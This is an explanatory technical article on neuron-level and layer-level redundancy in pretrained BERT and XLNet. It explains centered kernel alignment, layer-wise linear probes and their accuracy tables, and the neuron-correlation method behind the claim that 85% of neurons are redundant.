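# Neuron-level and layer-level redundancy in pretrained BERT and XLNet

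## BERT, XLNet and what redundancy means here

BERT and XLNet are neural networks that turn text into vectors, lists of numbers that a simple classifier can use to tag words or judge sentences. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT in *BERT* (2018), and Yang, Dai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google followed with a competitor in *XLNet* (2019). Redundancy here is, loosely, whatever part of those numbers a user could discard with little loss in performance. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT tried to measure it in both models in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They reported that 85% of the neurons across the network are redundant, and that at least 92% can be removed when only one task matters.

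By 2020, the large version of BERT, with 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), was already small compared with Nvidia's Megatron, with 8.3 billion, and Google's T5, with 11 billion. Yet researchers kept finding that they could prune such models (delete parts of them) or distill them (train a small model to imitate a large one) and lose little accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that researchers had chosen what to prune by trial and error. Few researchers had directly studied how much of the network was redundant, or where.

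### How a transformer encoder builds its vectors

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors that represent the token itself, its position, and which of two input sentences it belongs to. Twelve transformer blocks then update these vectors in sequence, and each block outputs a new 768-number vector for every token.

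*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design of a block, which has two parts. Self-attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens, so the vector for "bank" can be different near "river" than near "loan". A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. In an encoder, the type of transformer used in BERT, self-attention uses the tokens both before and after each token.

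Neither part replaces the vector it receives. If x is the vector going in, what comes out is

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)),

where Sublayer is the attention or the feed-forward step. The "x +" is the skip connection. It was there to help training: *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) describes it as a direct path for the gradient, the signal by which training adjusts the weights. The addition only works if both vectors have the same length, which is why Vaswani and colleagues gave the embeddings and all sub-layers one common width.

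This matters for redundancy because number 300 in the output of block 5 starts as number 300 in the output of block 4, and the two sub-layers of block 5 then add something to it. The architecture therefore makes neighboring layers somewhat similar, whatever the model learns. How much of that similarity survives depends on the size of the additions, which has to be measured.

Layer normalization, the other half of the formula, keeps the sums from drifting in scale. *Enhanced Transformer Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives it as

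y = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β,

with learned γ and β and a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The model applies it to each token's vector on its own. It rescales and shifts the 768 numbers but does not shuffle them, so number 300 remains number 300.

XLNet's blocks have the same skip connections and normalization as BERT's, but its embedding layer differs. BERT's embedding layer combines each word with its position and which sentence it belongs to. XLNet's contains only the word, because XLNet handles position inside the attention step, using relative distance.

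### What counts as a neuron

Dalvi and colleagues count the embedding output as a layer, so each model has 13 layers, made up of the embeddings and the outputs of the 12 blocks. The study used the Hugging Face library, whose *XLNet* documentation describes the same convention. A model returns one set of vectors for the embeddings and one for each block. Both base models have 768 neurons per layer, so each has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons per token.

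A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output vector. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) explain in a footnote to *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, a companion study by the same four researchers, that a dimension counts as a neuron even when something as complex as a whole transformer block produced it. This definition suits the purpose because people who use a pretrained model as a source of features receive these output vectors and can keep or drop each coordinate as a feature.

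In research on circuits, which tries to trace computations inside a network, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of the feed-forward network. In BERT-base, that network widens each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of the 3,072 through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to 768. The 12 blocks together hold 36,864 hidden units, none of which is among the 9,984 coordinates. Hidden units and coordinates also don't correspond one to one. A hidden unit can contribute to all 768 output coordinates, and each coordinate accumulates contributions from the attention step, thousands of hidden units and every earlier layer. A finding that most coordinates are dispensable therefore doesn't directly show how many hidden units are.

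### Two training objectives, and two bodies of text

Pretraining is the long, compute-intensive phase in which a model learns from raw text with no human labels. BERT's main pretraining task is to fill in blanks: 15% of the tokens are picked at random, and the model is trained to recover them from the words on both sides. If "hairy" is picked in "my dog is hairy", it is replaced with a special mask symbol 80% of the time, replaced with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and left unchanged the remaining 10%. Because any token might be a random substitute, the model has to keep a usable representation of every token. BERT is also trained to predict whether one passage follows another in the source text or comes from somewhere else.

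XLNet predicts words one after another in a random order. The words keep their positions in the sentence, and the attention step hides those that come later in the prediction order. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference from BERT with "New York is a city", where both models must predict "New" and "York". BERT predicts each word from "is a city" alone. If the random order puts "New" first, XLNet predicts "York" from both "is a city" and "New", and so learns that the two words depend on each other. XLNet is not trained on next-sentence prediction, because Yang and colleagues found no consistent gain from it.

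BERT and XLNet differ in their training data as well as in these objectives. BERT learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words. Yang and colleagues trained the base models in their paper on those two sources only, but according to the notes with their code, they trained the XLNet-base they released on the full data, which adds news and a large amount of web text. By their count, the full data is 32.89 billion word pieces, against 3.87 billion for Wikipedia and the books. The redundancy study took its models from a public library, so its XLNet-base was very probably the released one. Where XLNet is more redundant than BERT, possible causes therefore include the objective, the position scheme and more than eight times as much training text.

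### Probes, the oracle and the eleven tasks

Users can apply a pretrained model to a task in two ways. In fine-tuning, a user adds a small output layer and continues training the entire network on labeled examples. In the feature-based approach, the user keeps the network frozen and trains a separate classifier on the vectors it produces. The redundancy measurements use the feature-based approach, with a linear probe as the classifier. For each possible label, the probe multiplies every neuron's value by a weight and adds up the products. It predicts the label with the highest total. Durrani and colleagues reason that if such a simple model can predict a property, the vectors must already encode it.

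Training the probe means choosing weights θ that minimize

−Σ log P(correct label | word) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ².

The λ₁ term favors solutions that rely on a few neurons, while the λ₂ term favors spreading the weight over many. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001 and trained for ten passes over the data. For words split into several tokens, they used the last token's vector.

The oracle is the probe that takes all 9,984 neurons as input, and every reduced set of neurons has to come close to its score. It has about 439,000 weights for part-of-speech tagging, which uses 44 tags, and 12.7 million for CCG supertagging, which uses 1,272. The training set for each task is about 150,000 words. A probe this large for its data can overfit, and one with fewer inputs can beat it, so the oracle's score is a reference point rather than an upper limit. The probe may also memorize which word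 takes which tag instead of finding the tag in the vectors. Durrani and colleagues check for this by training the same probe on random tags.

The study uses eleven tasks. Four involve labeling every word, and the other seven, from the standard GLUE benchmark, involve labeling a sentence or a pair of sentences.

| Task | Vectors come from | What the probe predicts | Labels | Training examples | Evaluation examples |
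|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (POS) | pretrained model | noun, verb and so on | 44 | 149,973 | 47,344 |
| Semantic tags (SEM) | pretrained model | the word's class of meaning | 73 | 149,986 | 226,426 |
| Chunking | pretrained model | the phrase the word belongs to | 22 | 150,000 | 47,372 |
| CCG supertags | pretrained model | the word's detailed syntactic role | 1,272 | 149,990 | 55,353 |
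| SST-2 | fine-tuned model | positive or negative film review | 2 | 67,349 | 872 |
| MRPC | fine-tuned model | whether two news sentences match in meaning | 2 | 3,668 | 408 |
| MNLI | fine-tuned model | entailment, contradiction or neither | 3 | 392,702 | 9,815 |
| QNLI | fine-tuned model | whether a sentence answers a question | 2 | 104,743 | 5,463 |
| QQP | fine-tuned model | whether two questions are equivalent | 2 | 363,846 | 40,430 |
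| RTE | fine-tuned model | entailment or not | 2 | 2,490 | 277 |
| STS-B | fine-tuned model | how similar two sentences are | a score | 5,749 | 1,500 |

The size of each evaluation set affects how much a small difference means. On RTE, one percentage point is fewer than three sentence pairs. Dalvi and colleagues evaluated the GLUE tasks on the official development sets because the test labels are not public, and they held back part of the training data for tuning (5% according to their main text, 10% according to their appendix). They left out two GLUE tasks, CoLA and WNLI, because of irregular data and unstable fine-tuning.

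The second column of the table affects nearly every comparison between the two groups. For the word-level tasks, the probe uses the pretrained model without fine-tuning. For the sentence-level tasks, it uses a model already fine-tuned on the same task and receives one vector per layer for the whole input. That vector belongs to [CLS], a special token that BERT places at the start of every text. (XLNet's sentence classifier in the Hugging Face library uses the last token instead.) Fine-tuning first was reasonable because Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, since it has been trained only on next-sentence prediction.

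But fine-tuning trains the network to put the answer in the final [CLS] vector. The only new component in Devlin and colleagues' method is a weight matrix that turns this vector into label scores, which makes it a linear classifier much like the probe. If a few neurons are then enough to tell good reviews from bad, that may be largely because the network has just been trained to separate the two along a few directions. The same small number would mean something quite different in a model that had never seen the task. Comparing part-of-speech tagging with sentiment classification, for example, therefore mixes differences between the tasks with differences in whether the model was fine-tuned.

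### Three meanings of "redundant"

Dalvi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of redundancy. General redundancy is information that the pretrained model holds more than once, regardless of how the model is later used. They attribute it to surplus parameters and to training choices that push different parts of the network toward similar content. To look for it, they ran the models over the roughly 44,000 tokens in the development set of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. Each neuron produces one value per token, and they can compare its list of values with any other neuron's. Task-specific redundancy is the part of the model that a given task can do without, and they deliberately include neurons that are merely irrelevant to the task.

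Under the paper's short definition, which covers both kinds of redundancy, two neurons are redundant if they serve the same purpose in feature-based transfer to a downstream task. This fits awkwardly with general redundancy, which is supposed to hold without reference to any task. The paper is open about using the term broadly, and the choice is defensible, but it means "redundancy" refers to three different conditions.

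A neuron is **duplicated** when its values rise and fall with those of one other neuron, or exactly opposite to them. Correlating the two neurons' values detects this. A linear probe performs just as well after a perfect duplicate is removed, because it can shift the weight to the remaining copy.

A neuron can be **recoverable** from several others without resembling any of them, so pairwise correlation can miss much of this type of redundancy. Suppose 100 neurons vary independently with equal variance, and one more neuron is their sum. Its correlation with each of the 100 is 1/√100, or 0.1, so a search for similar pairs would miss it. But the 100 determine it completely, so adding it to a linear probe that already uses them provides no new information.

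A neuron can also be **irrelevant** to the task. It may carry information found nowhere else in the network, such as the tense of a verb, that a probe for some other property doesn't need. Removing it wouldn't hurt that probe's performance, though it could ruin another's. Such a neuron is redundant only relative to the task, which is very little evidence that the model stores the same information more than once.

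Removing neurons from a probe's input and measuring its accuracy cannot distinguish these three cases, because the probe remains accurate in all of them. It also leaves the language model unchanged, so all 12 blocks still run at full width and the neurons the probe ignores still feed the layers above. Durrani and colleagues identify this as the difficulty in using neuron rankings to make models smaller, because setting unimportant neurons to zero in a low layer changes the important ones in higher layers.

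## How similar the layers are, and which single layers suffice for a task

Dropping neurons from a probe's input cannot separate duplicated information from irrelevant information, so Dalvi and colleagues also compared layers without using a task. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to score how similar every pair of a model's 13 layers is. They then trained a separate probe on each layer to find which single layers are enough for a task. The CKA scores and the probe results sometimes indicate redundancy in different layers.

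### How centered kernel alignment works

Two layers can hold the same information in different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron would miss much of what they share. To avoid this, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compute how similar every pair of inputs is within each layer, then measure how well the two sets of similarities agree.

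Let X and Y be tables of activations with one row per token and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's average from it. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron of X and every neuron of Y. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, gives a geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two token-by-token similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. It runs from 0 to 1.

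A toy example with four words and two layers, X and Y, of two neurons each illustrates the arithmetic. Neuron 1 separates nouns from verbs in both layers. Neuron 2 tracks grammatical number in layer X, but in layer Y it tracks only whether the word ends in -s.

| Word | Neuron 1, both layers | Neuron 2, layer X | Neuron 2, layer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| barks (singular verb) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
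| bark (plural verb) | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Every column already averages zero. In each layer, the squared activations of neuron 1 sum to 16, those of neuron 2 sum to 4, and the dot product between the two neurons is 0. Both terms in the denominator are therefore √(16² + 4²) = √272. Across the layers, the only nonzero dot product is 16, between neuron 1 in one layer and neuron 1 in the other, so the numerator is 16² = 256. CKA is 256/272, or about 0.94.

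The score is high, even though the two layers differ in half their neurons, because neuron 1 has four times the variance of neuron 2 and CKA squares that ratio. If neuron 1 took the values 10 and −10 instead of 2 and −2, CKA would be 0.9999. A linear probe for number would still work on layer X and fail on layer Y, because no weighted sum of Y's neurons separates singular from plural.

Kornblith and colleagues write out the general version of this weighting. A layer's principal components are the uncorrelated directions in which its vectors vary, ordered from most variance to least. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its component i (up to a constant), and uᵢ the pattern of values along that component across the tokens, scaled to length 1. With μⱼ and vⱼ defined in the same way for Y,

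CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

Each match between two components counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

CKA does not change when a layer's neurons are reordered, the whole space is rotated or reflected, or every neuron is multiplied by the same constant. It changes when some neurons are scaled more than others. If neuron 2 of layer X is multiplied by 4, the CKA between X and the scaled copy is 0.47, although a linear probe can read exactly the same information from both. If a copy of layer X instead contains neuron 2 four times, its CKA with X is 0.86. This copy contains the same information as X, yet it scores lower than layer Y, which has lost grammatical number. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains more generally that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features all affect linear CKA, so two representations can align exactly without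 getting a high score.

Kornblith and colleagues made CKA depend on scale because any measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every full-rank layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, which makes it useless on small datasets. Another reason is that training also depends on scale, and networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large components. The small-dataset problem matters little for the redundancy study, which has far more tokens than neurons per layer. A linear probe can undo any invertible linear transformation by adjusting its weights, so CKA and a probe are sensitive to different things.

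Dalvi and colleagues chose CKA because it had identified related layers better than older measures. The evidence comes mainly from vision. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights and, for each layer of one copy, looked up the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked out the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best measure from an older family, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). On transformer encoders, every measure they tried did reasonably well, so the case for preferring CKA is weaker there.

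### Neighboring layers in BERT and XLNet

Dalvi and colleagues found that adjacent layers are very similar in both BERT and XLNet, especially in the lower layers. They took this as a sign that the encoded knowledge changes in small steps from one layer to the next. However, layers 11 and 12 are much less similar to each other than other adjacent pairs are. They speculate that training adapts the final layer closely to the pretraining objective, while the layers below encode more general linguistic knowledge.

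All four of them also co-wrote a wider comparison, *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020), which computed similarities within and between variants of BERT, XLNet, GPT, GPT-2 and the older recurrent model ELMo. Adjacent layers were again the most similar, both on the Penn Treebank and on a collection of English web text. Layers at the same relative depth in BERT-base and BERT-large also resembled each other. However, XLNet's lower layers were more like BERT's higher ones, which Wu and colleagues tentatively attributed to XLNet's training objective.

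They also compared individual neurons by matching each one with the neuron in another layer that correlated with it most strongly. The correlations were often high within a model but mostly not between models, even where CKA was fairly high. Skip connections would help produce this pattern, since they carry each coordinate upward through one model, while nothing aligns coordinate 300 of BERT with coordinate 300 of XLNet.

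### From similar to redundant

Dalvi and colleagues state the next step as a hypothesis: high similarity entails general redundancy. Skip connections are the most obvious reason to doubt it. Suppose the neurons in a layer vary independently with variance 1, and the next block adds to each of them an update of variance r that is unrelated to the layer's current contents and to the other updates. The CKA between the block's input and output is then

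1 / (1 + r).

If a block's update has a quarter of the existing variance, the similarity score is 0.8, even though everything the block added is new. After two such blocks the score is 0.64, and after three it is 0.51. A stack of skip connections can therefore produce high similarity between neighboring layers that fades with distance when each block makes a moderate contribution, even if no block repeats what another has done.

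Untrained models have the architecture but have learned nothing, so they directly test whether similarity between layers depends on training. Using CKA, Wu and colleagues found high similarity between layers of the same randomly initialized model. They name only GPT-2 and XLNet, so applying the result to BERT relies on its similar architecture. They also found that the bottom layers of trained models resemble many layers of untrained ones. One explanation they suggest is that a random network mostly passes its input upward without meaningful processing.

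Because untrained models also produce a bright diagonal in the heatmap, the diagonal alone is not evidence that BERT or XLNet learned this similarity, or that it comes from having more parameters than language modeling needs. Either claim would require a trained model to have higher similarity scores than an untrained model with the same design. The similarity still reflects redundancy, since even an untrained layer that passes its input along is redundant with the layer below.

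Similarity also depends on where the activations are recorded. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in ResNet-62, an image classifier with skip connections. Activations taken just after skip connections resembled one another, but activations from inside the blocks did not resemble them. The 13 layers of BERT and XLNet include only the embeddings and the block outputs, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether the blocks compute similar things.

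An experiment in the same paper shows how similarity can support a claim of redundancy. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but increasing it further reduced accuracy. In the deepest version, CKA was high between the last layer and more than half of the others. They then trained a classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. CKA showed that the later layers were similar, but the classifiers were needed to show that those layers added nothing to the task.

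### Sensitivity to a few directions

The variance weighting in the toy example also matters in BERT. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from layers of BERT-base, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe on the altered layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared that layer with the original. Their baseline was the distance between BERT models pretrained from different random starting weights.

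In the last layer, the CKA distance exceeded this baseline only after 97% of the components were deleted, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, the gap that remains after rotating one layer to fit the other as closely as possible, exceeded its baseline after about 85% of the components were deleted, when accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA exceeded its baseline at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

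The test is demanding because its baseline is the difference between two training runs. CKA may fall somewhat before the damage exceeds that baseline, and a reader of a heatmap could notice the smaller drop. But the experiment shows that BERT's last layer can lose most of its components, and much of its usable information about sentiment, while the change measured by CKA stays smaller than the change from using a different random seed.

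The largest components have the opposite effect. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes an artificial representation whose components are scaled as 100/1, 100/2, 100/3 and so on. Deleting just the largest component cuts CKA with the original from 1.0 to 0.27. The same arithmetic implies that keeping only that component would leave CKA at about 0.96. Kornblith and colleagues similarly found that the part shared by two trained image classifiers was concentrated in the largest components. In the next-to-last layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes.

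Ding and colleagues also provide the best evidence for CKA. They took all 12 block outputs from ten separately pretrained BERT-base models and checked whether layers that differed more from the best-performing layer also differed more in probe accuracy. For a question-answering task, the rank correlation was 0.88 with CKA, 0.86 with Procrustes distance and 0.76 with weighted CCA. For film reviews, the correlations were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.83. Weighted CCA did worse partly because it exaggerates the effect of random starting weights. By this measure, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model.

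CKA is therefore a reasonable way to order BERT's layers by how different they are, but the scores themselves are harder to interpret. A score of 0.95 may mean that two layers share almost everything, or that they share a few dominant directions and differ in hundreds of smaller ones that a probe could use.

### Similar layers that are far apart

Usama and Jung (2026) extended these comparisons to thirteen much larger language models, with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, they computed CKA for every pair of layers and counted a pair as highly similar if it scored at least 0.8. In every model, non-adjacent highly similar pairs outnumbered adjacent ones, by a factor of 3.6 in Qwen3-4B and up to 15.9 in SmolLM3-3B. They conclude that methods for shrinking a model should not look for redundancy only between adjacent layers.

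The ratios are less striking after accounting for the number of available pairs. A model with 28 layers has 27 adjacent pairs and 351 non-adjacent ones, so the ratio would be 13 if every pair were highly similar. Dividing the counts by the number of available pairs gives the following results for five of the models.

| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Non-adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above |
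|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 555 of 595 (93%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 125 of 351 (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 114 of 595 (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 (98%) | 200 of 1,081 (19%) |

Adjacent layers are at least as likely to be highly similar as non-adjacent ones, and much more likely in most of the thirteen models. But layers far apart can also be similar. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first three layers group with the last several.

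Layers can score above the 0.8 threshold for high similarity with one another and still be needed. All of Gemma-2-2B's layers score above it, but when Usama and Jung removed half of them and briefly retrained the rest, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10 to 55.

These results don't transfer directly to BERT and XLNet. Usama and Jung studied only decoders, which process text from left to right, and they list encoders as an open question. They compared one averaged vector per passage instead of one vector per word, which removes most differences between individual words. Their explanation also depends on where the models normalize. The thirteen models normalize the input to each sub-layer but not the running sum, so the sum can grow with depth, and later blocks then change it proportionally less. BERT and XLNet normalize the sum after each addition.

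### A probe for every layer

In their second measurement, Dalvi and colleagues tested performance instead of similarity. For each task, they trained a linear probe on each of the 13 layers and compared it with the oracle, the probe that uses all of them. A layer passes if its probe scores at least 99% as high as the oracle. The 1% tolerance is relative, so if the oracle scores 69.3%, a layer's probe must score at least 68.6%.

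Layers that pass are called redundant, meaning that each is one of several that could do the task alone. BERT's embedding layer fails on part-of-speech tagging, so it does not count as redundant, even though a tagger would lose little without it.

These are the accuracies for the word-level tasks, in percent, with passing layers in bold.

| Layer | BERT POS | BERT SEM | BERT CCG | BERT chunking | XLNet POS | XLNet SEM | XLNet CCG | XLNet chunking |
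|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95.2 | 92.0 | 90.1 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| Bar (99%) | 94.2 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Embeddings | 89.6 | 81.5 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 89.5 | 82.6 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 87.6 | 78.9 | 82.1 | **96.3** | **92.9** | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | **95.3** | **91.7** | 86.6 | 91.0 | **96.7** | **93.6** | **91.0** | **93.4** |
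| 3 | **95.5** | **92.3** | 88.0 | 92.0 | **96.8** | **93.5** | **91.8** | **94.2** |
| 4 | **96.0** | **93.0** | **89.6** | **94.0** | **96.7** | **93.4** | **92.1** | **94.2** |
| 5 | **96.0** | **93.2** | **90.4** | **94.0** | **96.6** | **93.2** | **92.4** | **93.9** |
| 6 | **96.3** | **93.4** | **91.6** | **94.9** | **96.3** | **92.6** | **92.0** | **94.2** |
| 7 | **96.2** | **93.3** | **91.9** | **95.1** | **96.1** | **92.3** | **91.9** | **94.0** |
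| 8 | **96.0** | **93.1** | **91.9** | **94.8** | **95.8** | **91.9** | **91.6** | **93.5** |
| 9 | **95.8** | **92.9** | **91.6** | **94.5** | **95.3** | **91.6** | **91.4** | 93.1 |
| 10 | **95.6** | **92.5** | **91.2** | **94.1** | 94.9 | 91.2 | **90.8** | 92.1 |
| 11 | **95.4** | **92.3** | **90.9** | **93.9** | 94.6 | 90.8 | **90.2** | 91.1 |
| 12 | **95.1** | **92.0** | **90.2** | 93.2 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 85.9 |

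In BERT, 11 layers suffice on their own for part-of-speech tagging, 11 for semantic tagging, 9 for CCG supertagging and 8 for chunking. In XLNet, the most for any task is 10, for CCG supertagging. Dalvi and colleagues take this as evidence that information about core linguistic tasks is spread across the network.

The rule is more lenient for some tasks than for others. BERT's embeddings contain no information about the surrounding words, yet a probe on them tags parts of speech with 89.6% accuracy, because most words usually take the same tag. The oracle adds 5.6 points, and the tolerance is about a sixth of that gain. For CCG, the oracle adds 20 points and the tolerance is less than a twentieth of the gain, so the rule is stricter.

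The threshold is also rather low, because the best single layer beats the oracle in seven of the eight columns and ties it in the eighth. If a layer instead had to reach 99% of the best score in its column, the total number of passes across the four tasks would fall from 39 to 25 in BERT and from 35 to 25 in XLNet. Word-level information would still be available in many layers, but the two models would no longer differ in how many. Whether some layers pass is uncertain, because the oracle's own score varies between experiments. For BERT's part-of-speech tagging, the appendix reports it as 95.2% in one place and 95.7% in another.

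XLNet's best layers for word-level tasks are lower than BERT's. After one block, XLNet reaches 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and BERT reaches 93.1%, although their embedding layers perform about equally. XLNet also loses much more accuracy than BERT at the top. From layer 11 to layer 12, its accuracy drops from 90.2% to 86.0% on CCG, where the oracle is 90.8%, and from 91.1% to 85.9% on chunking. Taking features only from the final layer, a common default, would therefore give noticeably worse word-level information with XLNet than with BERT.

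Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found the same difference using another kind of probe and other tasks, including recognizing names and working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Their probe gives a layer a higher score when a classifier can learn the labels from it quickly as well as accurately. XLNet's linguistic knowledge was concentrated in earlier layers than BERT's, and in both models it declined toward the top. They suggest that the final layers have to turn context-rich vectors back into something suited to predicting particular words. That could explain a decline in either model, but not why XLNet's is so much steeper.

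Comparing the heatmaps with the probe accuracies shows that similar layers can still differ in how well they support a task. Neighboring layers are most similar in the lower part of the network, where probe accuracy also rises most. Between BERT's layers 1 and 2, chunking accuracy rises by 8.9 points and CCG accuracy by 7.7. Between layers 11 and 12, where similarity drops, neither changes by more than 0.7 points. One possible explanation is that the last block stretches some directions more than others, which would lower CKA but have little effect on a linear probe. In XLNet, however, the low similarity of the last two layers coincides with a loss of word-level information.

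### Sentence-level tasks need the upper layers

Far fewer layers are sufficient on their own for the sentence-level tasks, and all of them are in the upper part of the network, at layer 5 and up in XLNet and layer 8 and up in BERT.

| Task | BERT oracle | BERT best layer | BERT layers that pass | XLNet oracle | XLNet best layer | XLNet layers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 8–12 | 92.4 | 94.5 | 7–12 |
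| MRPC | 86.0 | 87.3 | 11–12 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 8–12 |
| MNLI | 81.7 | 82.0 | 11–12 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 7–12 |
| QNLI | 90.2 | 90.4 | 11–12 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 7–12 |
| QQP | 91.2 | 91.1 | 11–12 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 5–12 |
| RTE | 69.3 | 66.4 | none | 71.1 | 71.8 | 10–12 |
| STS-B | 89.7 | 89.7 | 11–12 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 9–12 |

Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. They argue that judging a sentence requires long-range context, which only the higher layers have. The experimental setup gives two other reasons to expect the same result.

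Fine-tuning trains the network to produce its output at the top layer. Wu and colleagues found with CKA that it changes the upper layers of BERT and XLNet much more than the lower ones. When they froze BERT's bottom six layers during fine-tuning, accuracy on MNLI went from 84.05% to 84.00%. When they froze the top six instead, it fell only to 82.53%, so the lower half of the network can evidently do most of the adapting when the upper half is frozen.

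The probes also read only the [CLS] vector. In the embedding layer, this vector is the same for every input, so the probe can do no better than guess the most common label, and both models score exactly 50.9% on SST-2 and 68.4% on MRPC. In later layers, the vector collects information from the other tokens through attention. A low score at layer 3 shows that little of the relevant information has reached [CLS] by then, though the other tokens' vectors may already contain it.

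A layer can fail the 1% rule and still score fairly close to the oracle. On STS-B, a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are, BERT scores 10.4 at layer 2, 54.5 at layer 3 and 84.9 at layer 4, against an oracle score of 89.7. Only layers 11 and 12 pass the rule, but most of the improvement has occurred by layer 4.

No single BERT layer suffices for RTE. The best one, layer 11, classifies 184 of the 277 sentence pairs correctly, compared with 192 for the oracle. The task may need information from several layers at once, but a difference of eight pairs is weak evidence for that.

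Across the seven tasks, XLNet has 38 passes and BERT has 15, and the claim that XLNet is more redundant rests partly on this gap. Some of the gap comes from weak oracles. On QQP, XLNet's oracle scores 87.2% while layers 6 and 7 alone reach 89.9%, so a layer could be more than three points worse than the best one and still pass. Poor training is a more plausible cause than overfitting, since this probe has some 20,000 weights and more than 300,000 training examples. Fayyaz and colleagues found that the length of XLNet's vectors varies drastically between layers, at least before fine-tuning, and a probe that reads all the layers together with fixed training settings may train poorly on such vectors. If the threshold is 99% of the oracle or the best single layer, whichever scores higher, XLNet's total drops to 29 and BERT's to 14, so XLNet still has about twice as many.

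### Why a layer that suffices is not a copy

Dalvi and colleagues point out that layers that pass need not be identical or represent their knowledge in the same way. In the toy example, a probe that tells nouns from verbs works perfectly on both layer X and layer Y, so either layer suffices for that task. But a linear probe can recover grammatical number only from layer X.

Layers 2 and 12 of BERT each suffice for part-of-speech tagging, scoring 95.3% and 95.1%. They are not interchangeable, though, because layer 2 scores 86.6% on CCG supertagging and layer 12 scores 90.2%. A linear probe can get syntactic detail from layer 12 that it cannot get from layer 2, but part-of-speech tagging does not need that detail.

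Two layers can give equal accuracy on a task without holding the same information about it. Two probes that are each right 95% of the time may be wrong about different words, in which case a probe with access to both layers could beat either. The oracle should reveal such gains, and on the word-level tasks it never beats the best single layer. This is some evidence that the layers' mistakes overlap, but the test is unreliable because the oracle does worse than a probe that uses only part of its input.

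A probe on a single layer still depends on all the layers beneath it. Although eleven of BERT's layers each suffice on their own, a user cannot delete an arbitrary ten of them. For part-of-speech tagging, the user can stop after layer 2 and skip the ten layers above it, but using layer 12 requires running all twelve.

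## Grouping neurons that carry correlated signals

Two layers can differ overall even when many of their neurons carry similar signals. CKA gives one score for each pair of layers, so it cannot identify which neurons repeat one another. To identify them, Dalvi and colleagues sorted all 9,984 neurons of each model into groups with correlated activations, kept one neuron from each group, and trained probes on the neurons that remained. For BERT, the probes did about as well on 15% of the neurons as on all of them, which is the basis for the claim that 85% are redundant.

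### From activations to distances

The method first records every neuron's value on each word of a text, giving a list of T numbers per neuron for a text of T words. It pools the neurons from all 13 layers, so a neuron in layer 3 can be grouped with one in layer 9.

The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of neurons, almost 50 million pairs in all. If neurons x and y have the values xₜ and yₜ on word t, and averages x̄ and ȳ over the whole text, then

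corr(x, y) = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²).

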